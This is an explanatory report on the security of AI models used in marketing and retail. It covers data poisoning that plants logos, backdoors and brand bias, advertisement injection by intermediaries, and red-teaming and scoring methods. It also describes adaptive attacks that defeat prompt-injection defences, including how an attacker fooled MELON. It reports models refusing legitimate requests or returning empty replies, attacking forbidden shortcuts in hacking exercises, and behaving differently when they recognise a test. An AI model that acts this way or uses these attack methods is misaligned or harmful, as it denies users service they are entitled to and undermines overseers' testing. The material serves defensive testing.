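The researchers poisoned two datasets, one of 3,000 varied images made with the image generator Midjourney and one of 78 tarot cards. They fine-tuned SDXL on each, generated 100 images from new prompts and used software to count those with the logo. They also tested triggers that ordinary users type on their own. In one version, only the poisoned images had "4K, high quality" in their captions, and in another, the logo appeared only in pictures of backpacks. The table shows how often the logo appeared after training on the Midjourney images.

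| Share of training images with the logo | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "Backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | not tested | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |

Without a trigger, an attacker needs to alter about 750 of 3,000 training images for the logo to appear in one of every ten generated images. That is realistic if a team downloads the attacker's whole dataset, but not if it collects images from many independent sources. When the logo was tied to backpacks, altering about 150 images had slightly more effect than altering all 3,000 without a trigger. A company that sells backpacks might want the logo to appear only on backpacks anyway.

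These rates are probably somewhat too high. When the researchers showed people the logo and the images in which the software had detected it, people agreed that it was there in 85% of cases. Adjusting for this would lower the 45% rate to about 38%, although the software may also have missed some heavily stylised logos.

To test whether people would notice the poisoning, the researchers showed them 25 altered and 25 original training images, one at a time, and warned them that some might be manipulated. Participants flagged few of the altered images but easily spotted logos pasted at random. OpenAI's GPT-4o did little better. The study did not test whether someone who wasn't looking for a logo would notice it in the poisoned model's output, a question that matters more to a brand about to publish a picture.

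The poisoned model was otherwise about as good as a clean one, so checking its quality would not reveal the attack. When the researchers trained another model on the poisoned model's pictures, that model's pictures also contained the logo.

Checking images one at a time fails because each altered picture looks plausible by itself. In tests, GPT-4o often found the logo when shown several pictures together and asked about repeated patterns, though not in every poisoned image. Checking a large dataset this way would also be expensive.

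### A backdoor from 250 documents

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that when an attacker poisons a language model's pretraining data, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the data. Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

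They measured gibberish by perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Poisoning 0.1% of the text would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

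This backdoor only made a model useless when the trigger appeared. A competitor who knew the trigger could use it to break a chatbot's answers, but not to promote a product or steal data. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, or demonstrate a complete attack on a real developer. They put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get pages of gibberish past the developer's quality filters. The experiments also did not show whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

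A second backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Its success also depended on the number of poisoned examples, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The fine-tuning results matter more to a marketing team. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected the attack. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a similar pattern in fine-tuned open and closed models. A company therefore cannot count on a large amount of clean data to make a few poisoned examples harmless.

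### Poisoned answers that favour a brand

Other experiments planted behaviour with more commercial value. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker is a contractor paid to write fine-tuning examples. In one attack, a model summarised a customer's complaint about broken glass and then recommended a fictional shop.

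Twenty-five poisoned examples, or 0.25% of the data, biased 69.4% of the model's answers on the targeted task. The researchers then used distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The smaller model was biased in 76.9% of answers, although the attacker had never touched its training data. Filters for unusual text, bias detectors and models used as judges all failed to catch the attack. A company that distils a cheap model for its shop could therefore inherit an advert that an attacker planted in someone else's model.

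The success rate of data poisoning can vary widely between models. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) used 100 poisoned examples to train models to call McDonald's a famous AI company when a trigger appeared. The attack worked in 95% of cases on Llama 3.1 and 100% on Mistral, but only 44% on Qwen2.5.

### Advertisement embedding

A company can also receive promotional answers without doing any training. In *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents*, Guo, Tang and Huang (2025) describe two ways to cause this, which they call advertisement embedding attacks.

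One attack uses an intermediary that resells access to models such as Gemini, which the attacker either runs or hijacks. The customer's question passes through the attacker's server, which adds hidden instructions and promotional material before forwarding it. The server could also edit the answer on its way back. In a demonstration on Gemini 2.5, a question about investing produced a recommendation for an invented gambling site.

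In one attack, the attacker downloads a popular open model, fine-tunes it on promotional answers and uploads it again for others to use. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their models in an hour on a single consumer graphics card. The altered models gave almost 100% of the planned answers to questions from the attacker's own dataset. This shows that the models memorised the answers, but not that they would insert adverts into new conversations.

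As a defence, the researchers instructed the model to ignore requests to insert promotions. They report that this worked against hidden instructions but not against altered weights. It also would not help against an intermediary that edits finished answers.

Guo and colleagues say they found the attack in underground markets, where sellers distributed models altered to send people to gambling sites. But the source they cite for this is a 2023 demonstration in which researchers made a model spread false news, so the gambling models remain undocumented.

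There is better evidence that intermediaries tamper with answers in other ways. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free services that forward requests to models. One paid service and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Seventeen services accessed cloud login details the researchers had planted as bait.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 services and found no confirmed injected content in 3,332 answers about code and software setup. This is compatible with one paid service in 28 tampering with answers, because at that rate a random sample of 20 would contain no offender about half the time. The researchers also didn't ask for product recommendations, where an advert would be most likely to appear.

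Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Hidden instructions could explain the extra tokens, but so could inaccurate accounting.

An intermediary may also supply a different model from the one it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three such services and found evidence of this for some of their models. A customer who chose a model for its robustness might then be using an untested one.

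### Marketing practices that create exposure

Four common practices give attackers these opportunities.

| Practice | What an attacker could do | Seen outside research? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an image generator to the public | Produce harmful pictures that carry the brand | Harmful pictures, yes, on a huge scale with Grok |
| Fine-tuning on scraped or shared images | Make the model add a logo | No known case |
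| Downloading community models and datasets | Hide promotion in a model, or run malicious code on the company's computers | Malicious code, yes. Hidden promotion, only Guo and colleagues' undocumented report |
| Buying or reselling access through an intermediary | Insert adverts or malicious code into answers | Malicious code, yes. Adverts, no documented case |

*Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (2024) records nine harmful dataset-loading scripts on the sharing site Hugging Face. The scripts could attack the computer of anyone who used the datasets, but they did not poison a model. The closest known case to embedded advertising is Haiou, the package that made a programming agent advertise an AI gateway. Haiou changed an instruction file, not the model's weights.

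The lack of known cases of logo poisoning is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because a successful attack looks like an ordinary picture and few companies check for such attacks.

A team that fine-tunes an image generator can quickly check it for inserted logos before use by generating 50 images from ordinary prompts and looking at them side by side for a repeated mark. If a logo appears in 10.5% of images, the probability that at least one of the 50 contains it is 1 − 0.895⁵⁰, or 99.6%. The prompts should cover the products the brand sells, since a logo tied to backpacks may never appear in pictures of tents. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training even when nobody has poisoned the data, so the team should repeat its other safety tests.

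An agency that resells model access to its clients is an intermediary, and an attacker who takes over its server could alter the answers every client receives. Clients can send the same questions to the official service and compare the answers and token counts. If the agency's counts are much higher for no clear reason, clients have reason to ask what it adds to their prompts.

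## How robustness is tested and scored before release

The attack success rate measured before release depends on which attacks the testers chose, how many attempts they made, how they judged the results and which safeguards they left on.

### The steps of a test

Suppose the outdoor retailer wants to know whether customers can talk its chatbot into discounts that nobody approved. A test could go like this:

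1. Write the threat model. The attacker is a customer who can send up to 40 messages in a conversation, cannot see the system prompt and wants a discount code.
2. Choose the attacks. The testers collect methods that such a customer could use, such as false claims of authority and gradual escalation, and write several versions of each.
3. Run the attacks on a copy of the whole product, with its tools connected to invented customers and orders. Replies vary, so the testers run each attack more than once.
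4. Judge each result. Here an attack succeeds if the shop's software creates a code, whatever the chatbot writes.
5. Compute a rate, and say what it is a share of. If the testers try 50 attacks 20 times each and get ten successes, 1% of attempts succeeded. But if those ten successes came from ten different attacks, 20% of the attacks worked at least once.
6. Decide on release. The company should set its limit before it sees the results, because a disappointing rate is easy to excuse afterwards. If the rate is too high, it can fix the product and test again, or take away the tool that creates codes.
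7. Retest after any change to the model, the system prompt, the tools or the documents. DPD's chatbot swore at a customer the day after an update.

Tests differ most in how the testers choose their attacks.

### Static test sets

A static test set is a fixed list of known attacks that testers run unchanged against every system. It is cheap to run and lets a company compare this month's chatbot with last month's.

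*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists 510 harmful behaviours that a model should refuse. About a fifth involve reproducing copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, which could embarrass a company that generates adverts. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one method, but no method worked on all of them. Testers can reuse the prompts from such a run as a static test set, but running the attack methods afresh against a new model makes a harder test.

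*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents against indirect prompt injection. Each agent carries out 97 tasks in simulated workplace, messaging, banking and travel accounts. In 629 test cases, the data it reads contains an attacker's instruction. The software records whether the attacker succeeds and whether the agent still does the user's task. Researchers can add attacks, but a score on the supplied attacks does not measure robustness to different ones.

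AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots from "poor" to "excellent" across 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons published 12,000 prompts for practice and kept another 12,000 secret so that developers could not train on the prompts that determine the grade. Most of these prompts ask for harmful content without an elaborate attack. A separate MLCommons jailbreak test measures how far a model's score falls when an attacker disguises the requests.

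Keeping tests secret matters because developers train models on so much text that it can include published tests. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem data leakage. A model may then refuse the exact prompts in a published test but still comply when an attacker rewords them.

Lists of test prompts also become too easy as models improve. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the jailbreak examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. By September 2026, it had retired two of its prompt injection tests because recent models almost always passed them. None of these lists tests whether the outdoor retailer's chatbot will give away a tent.

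### Human red teams

Red teaming means having people or programs attack a system, with permission, to find its failures. Microsoft has done this for more than 100 products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise testers to consider what a product can do and what harm could follow before choosing attacks. The same model may need different tests in a copywriting tool and in a customer chatbot.

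Simple methods often worked for Microsoft's team. One model that accepted text and images resisted harmful requests in text but complied when the team wrote the instructions onto an image. A video-processing product had an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems through a crafted file, a flaw that testing the model alone would have missed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking because a red team can discover kinds of failure that are not already on a benchmark's list. People can also recognize problems that a program may miss, such as a slogan that is insulting in Brazil. But the Microsoft report presents lessons and case studies without success rates, so it cannot show which kinds of product are safest. A small team's findings also depend heavily on who is in the team.

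### Public competitions and bug bounties

A public competition brings in far more attackers. The organisers put models into simulated products and pay people who get them to break rules. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe one, run by Gray Swan, in which participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attempts against 22 agents. Just over 60,000 of these, or about 3%, succeeded, but nearly every agent broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

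Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed another Gray Swan competition, this one on indirect prompt injection. Their co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Such competitions can test rival developers' models on the same tasks, which makes comparisons fairer. But contestants focus on whatever wins prizes and submit many careless attempts, so the success rate partly reflects the contest's rules.

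Bug bounties usually cover live products, so they can uncover faults in the software around the model, such as the one behind Inti De Ceukelaire's trick with emailed chat transcripts. Google uses internal and external programmes to find new attacks on Gemini in Workspace, its office software, and catalogues them to build defences. A bounty produces a list of flaws but no success rate, because nobody counts the failed attempts.

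### Automated attackers

Programs can search for attacks automatically. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one called Actor Critic. An attacking model suggests an injection meant to extract private information from a user's conversation. The target system returns a score for how likely the injection is to work, and the attacking model revises it. Since a real attacker would not know what the conversation contains, Google measures each injection's success across many different conversations. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind runs a range of attacks that adapt to their target, and repeats them continuously on past, current and future versions of Gemini.

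OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red against defending models, so that both sides improved. It then tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of Dziemian and colleagues' indirect injection arena. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. These figures do not show how many attempts each side needed.

OpenAI let GPT-Red attack an AI-powered vending machine in its office. GPT-Red did not have full knowledge of the model or the software around it, but The Decoder reports that it changed prices and cancelled other customers' orders. A retailer could use both actions as attack goals in its own test.

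An automated attacker pursues only the goals people give it. It also needs an accurate judge, because it learns from the judge's verdicts and will repeat any trick the judge wrongly counts as a success.

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static test set | Known failures that return after an update | New attacks, and breaches of one company's own rules |
| Human red team | New kinds of failure, and harms that take judgement to recognise | Failures that appear once in thousands of attempts |
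| Public competition | A wide variety of attacks, and weaknesses that rival models share | Anything outside the organisers' scenarios |
| Bug bounty | Flaws in the live product, including its ordinary software | Embarrassing answers that earn no reward |
| Automated attacker | Weaknesses that take many attempts to reach | Harms that nobody set as a goal |

### How the number of attempts changes the rate

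As with repeated sampling of a chatbot, an attack that works in 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. This assumes that every case (one attack goal in one setting) is equally vulnerable.

Suppose instead that the attack always works in 1% of cases and never works in the rest. One attempt per case again gives a rate of 1%, and so do 100 attempts. In general, if the attack succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ in case *i*, the share of cases broken within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ over all cases. The following table compares three products with the same attack success rate after one attempt.

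| Where the attack works | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every case, 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| In a tenth of cases, 10% of the time | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| In one case in 100, every time | 1% | 1% | 1% |

These products also need different remedies. Limiting the number of messages would help the first product a lot, but not the third, whose developer has to find and fix the weak case.

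Real results can fall between these extremes. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical computer interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every case had been equally vulnerable, the rate would have reached 86% after 10 attempts and practically 100% after 200, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others. A tester therefore cannot calculate the rate for 200 attempts from the rate for one, and has to run the attempts.

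An attack may still succeed occasionally even if it never does in testing. If the true success rate were 1%, testers would see no successes in 300 independent trials about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The 95% upper limit on the success rate after 300 trials with no successes is therefore about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. For example, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3% on similar scenarios.

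The upper limit is valid only if the trials are independent. Running 30 attacks ten times each gives 300 trials, but if each attack either always works or never does, the repeats add no information. The upper limit is then about 9.5%, the same as for 30 trials. It also applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker who studies the defence may find a more effective attack.

### When the judge is wrong

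A large test can produce tens of thousands of replies, so testers often use another model to judge them. Let *s* be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is *p*, then

measured rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

The judge's errors affect a product's score more as the product becomes more robust. Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks (*s*) and wrongly flags 2% of failed ones (*f*). If half of the attacks really succeed, the measured rate is 46%, which is close enough for most purposes. If only 1% succeed, the measured rate is 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes are mistakes.

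Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge will report a false success. If a judge wrongly marks only 0.1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, it would report at least one false success in 9.5% of cases after 100 failed attempts on each.

Testers can have people label a random sample of replies to estimate *s*, the share of successful attacks that the judge detects, and *f*, the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. The corrected success rate is then *p* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). When successes are rare, people can instead check every reported success and a random sample of reported failures, to find successes that the judge missed. OpenAI checked a judge's verdicts after GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test. Some of the reported successes were the judge's mistakes, and the rest appeared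 to reflect a real decline.

People can also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's examples of jailbroken output from Claude Fable 5 and concluded that some had not come from that model and that the rest was general information that was already public. Anthropic benefits from a stricter definition of a jailbreak than a researcher with a finding to announce does. A shop can avoid many such arguments by judging an attack by what its software recorded, such as a refund or a discount code. Before the test begins, it also needs to define in writing what counts as an insult or a false promise.

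### Counting refusals of legitimate requests

Testers need to report both the attack success rate and how often the product refuses or fails to complete legitimate requests, because a chatbot that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

Reco, the security vendor that tested an Agentforce agent, found that two Claude models reached nearly identical safety scores in different ways. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time. Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time, and tended to point out the planted instruction and explain why it would not follow it. These figures come from attack tests, so they do not show how often honest customers would get an empty response. But a customer whose innocent question triggered one would get no help or explanation.

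Models that resist attacks better sometimes also refuse more harmless requests. In tests of coding requests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones.

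For a shop, even a small rate of unnecessary refusals can matter more than the attacks. Suppose its chatbot has 10,000 honest conversations a day and 20 attacks. A guardrail that wrongly blocks 1% of honest conversations would turn away 100 customers a day to stop at most 20 attackers.

### Results from developers and outside testers

The table gives results that developers and outside testers reported in 2026 for prompt injection. Each percentage is the attacker's success rate.

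| Model | Test | Attempts and safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated direct injections | Average per query | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect injections | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's indirect injections | 15 per scenario, safeguards on | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's indirect injections | 15 per scenario | 27.0% |
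| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's broader test of agents | 15 per case | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive injections in coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer interface | 200, safeguards off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer interface | 200, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200, safeguards off | 0% |

The Astra results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). The Fable 5 figure comes from a summary by the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026), which also gives 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark.

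Two models from the same family can differ considerably in how well they resist indirect injections. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol matched Astra on direct injections, but 2.87% of indirect injections succeeded against Sol. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, indirect injections succeeded nearly 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra. A company that deploys Sol should not rely on Astra's score.

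OpenAI tested Astra against a fixed list of jailbreaks and against attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns. Astra passed the second test only if it gave no harmful help in any of the allowed attempts, and it did better than earlier models. On a set of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Newer models will not necessarily match these results. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found its new models less resistant to jailbreaks and partly made up for the decline by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. A company that moved to either model in November needed to run its own tests again, even if the previous version had passed.

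### Why figures from different system cards are rarely comparable

Claude Opus 5's fourfold advantage over GPT-6 Astra in the table may come partly from differences between the tests, unless both models faced the same attacks in the same software. Gray Swan supplied both tests and allowed 15 attempts in each, but Astra's result comes from 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use.

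Such differences can be large. Astra's rate was 0.21% per query in OpenAI's test and 8.5% over 15 attempts in Gray Swan's. If attempts are independent, a rate of 0.21% per attempt gives at most 3.1% over 15, so the number of attempts alone cannot explain the gap. Gray Swan's attacks or scenarios must have been harder for Astra. One likely reason is that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra against injections and to generate the tests. By contrast, OpenAI took half the prompts for its jailbreak list from an attacker it had kept out of training.

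The way testers collect attacks can also favour one model over another. OpenAI's attackers produced the jailbreak list by trying to break GPT models, which OpenAI says is why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on it. Attacks selected because they beat an old model will make its successor look better by comparison, even if new attacks would work equally well on both.

Tests also differ in the safeguards they include. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the filters that protect its products, because it wanted to measure the model's own resistance. The product, which includes those filters, should be harder to break than the model alone. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos cover misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Testers who report a jailbreak rate in those fields therefore have to state which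 of the two they attacked.

The ranking of two models can depend on the test. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), however, Astra made forbidden attacks more often than Sol (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Both sets of tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards. They measured the models' own misbehaviour rather than their resistance to outsiders, but robustness rankings could depend on the scenarios in the same way.

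OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its cards, because its policies, judges and datasets change. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If a model is more careful during tests, its score will understate the danger to a real product.

### What is left for the company deploying the model

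A developer tests for harms that concern most of its customers. OpenAI's fixed list of jailbreaks, for example, covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI does not know the outdoor retailer's returns policy, which tools the retailer's chatbot can use, or who can write the reviews the chatbot reads.

OpenAI's direct injection test is the closest to the retailer's problem, since it measures whether users can override the operator's instructions. Astra's 99.99% success rate on this test is reassuring about open attempts to override them, but less so about lies that appear to fit the retailer's rules, such as a made-up approval from a manager.

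The developer's figures can therefore help the retailer choose a model, but the retailer still has to test the product it builds with that model. If it buys a finished chatbot, as the Chevrolet dealer did, it should ask which version the vendor tested, with which tools and how many attempts, and it should still test the chatbot with its own prompt and documents.

### A test plan for a retailer's chatbot

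Suppose the outdoor retailer's chatbot can search orders, recommend products and issue discount codes of up to 10%. Its test plan might look like this. The limits in this plan are examples, and a real company would set them according to how much harm each failure could do.

| What the attacker wants | What they can write | The attack succeeds if | Limit for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's details | Chat messages | The reply contains any detail of an invented customer's order | No successes |
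| Another customer's order cancelled | Chat messages | The order record changes | No successes |
| A discount above 10% | Chat messages, order notes | The checkout accepts the code | No successes |
| A false promise to quote later | Chat messages | The reply offers a price or refund that the policy rules out | 1% of cases |
| An insult to share online | Chat messages | Two reviewers agree that the reply is insulting | 1% of cases |
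| More sales for one tent | A product review | The chatbot recommends the tent more often than it does without the review | No clear increase |
| Free programming help | Chat messages | The reply contains usable code | 5% of cases |

For each goal, the team could start with known methods, then give several employees an afternoon to find others. An automated attacker could extend the search. Each case should get as many attempts as the live product allows one customer. If the product sets no limit, the team has to choose a number and report it with the rate.

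The team might try 300 different attacks on each of the first three goals and see none succeed. The true success rate for similar attacks could still be up to 1%, which is too high for customer records. The retailer should therefore have ordinary software check that an order belongs to the customer asking about it, rather than rely on the chatbot to do so.

The team also needs several hundred requests from honest customers, ideally taken from past conversations. Some should resemble attacks. A customer might tell the chatbot to ignore her last message because she typed the wrong size, or might really have the manager's approval for a late return. An outdoor shop also gets questions about knives and stove fuel, which a strict filter could misclassify as dangerous. The team would record how many of these requests got a correct answer, and the retailer would also set a limit for these failures.

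Any attack that succeeds should go into the shop's own static test set. OpenAI similarly checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. The shop can run its set automatically whenever someone edits the system prompt, and repeat the full test when the model or the tools change.

### Legal duties to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

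The Act also requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be robust, with measures against data poisoning and manipulated inputs. These duties do not yet apply as of December 2026, and a shop's chatbot or advert generator would rarely count as high-risk.

A retailer that uses a supplier's chatbot is normally a "deployer" under the EU AI Act. If the retailer has a chatbot built and launches it under its own name, it may become the "provider". As the provider, it must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, but the Act does not require it to test an ordinary shopping chatbot with adversarial attacks before release.

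EU data protection law may require some testing. A company whose chatbot handles personal data must protect that data, and Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation lists regular testing of security measures among the steps to take where appropriate. Such testing would cover attempts to extract another customer's order, but not attempts to make the chatbot write offensive text.

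## Why low attack rates in tests fail against adaptive attackers

In an adaptive attack, the attacker watches how a defence responds and keeps changing the attack until it works. Several defences that stopped nearly every attack in a static test set have stopped very few adaptive ones.

### How an adaptive attack works

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. Suppose a marketplace adds a filter to its shopping assistant, and a seller still wants planted text to put its kettle at the top of the list:

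1. Propose: the seller writes several versions of the kettle's description.
2. Score: the seller asks the assistant for a kettle and notes how high each version ranks and whether the filter removed anything.
3. Select: the seller keeps the versions that came closest.
4. Update: the seller changes those versions, or the method of writing new ones, and starts again.

The score has to distinguish near misses from attempts that came nowhere close, because with only success or failure recorded, the loop would amount to random guessing. In their search attacks, Nasr and colleagues had a separate model grade each attempt from 1 to 10.

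The loop can take four forms:

- A gradient attack uses the model's weights to calculate which tokens to change. Kumar and Lakkaraju's string for the coffee machine came from such an attack.
- In reinforcement learning, a model writes the attacks and receives a reward for those that score well. Training then adjusts its weights so that it writes more like them.
- A search attack keeps a pool of candidates and has a language model rewrite the best ones. The model's own weights stay the same.
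- Human attackers read the reply, guess why the attempt failed and try something else.

An attacker can do well without access to the model's weights. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked agents that ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A search that used only the agent's outputs succeeded in about 45% of attempts, compared with 24% for the best gradient attack, which needs the weights. Random token changes worked about as well as those calculated from the weights.

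### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences with these methods. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
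|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, at least 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

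These rates come from different tests and models, so they do not rank the defences.

Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the tool output probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. The attacking model's search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about this check. When the model was given a description of MELON, it wrote text that called for the harmful action only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

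The difference between static and adaptive results is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest static attack with the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones.

### Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching

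A static test can miss weaknesses in two simple defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside material, and tells the model to focus on the trusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, so that the request comes last. Either would be easy to add to a shop's chatbot.

Nasr and colleagues tested both defences on tasks from AgentDojo, the set of simulated office, banking and travel accounts. AgentDojo's own fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The results for individual models are more mixed. Each cell in the table shows the success rate of the fixed attack, then that of the search attack.

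| Model | Neither defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

The 1% rate was measured on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections. The training accounts for most of that low rate, which was only 5% without Spotlighting. Neither the training nor Spotlighting did much to protect the model against the search.

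GPT-5 Mini was harder to break. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate on it from 75% to 47%. The static test could not detect this benefit because the fixed attack never worked on this model, even without spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

In one successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching, a defense that repeats the user's request, the planted text presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request gives the model no reason to skip such a step. A filter may also miss the planted text because it resembles an ordinary company procedure.

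### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people took part. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

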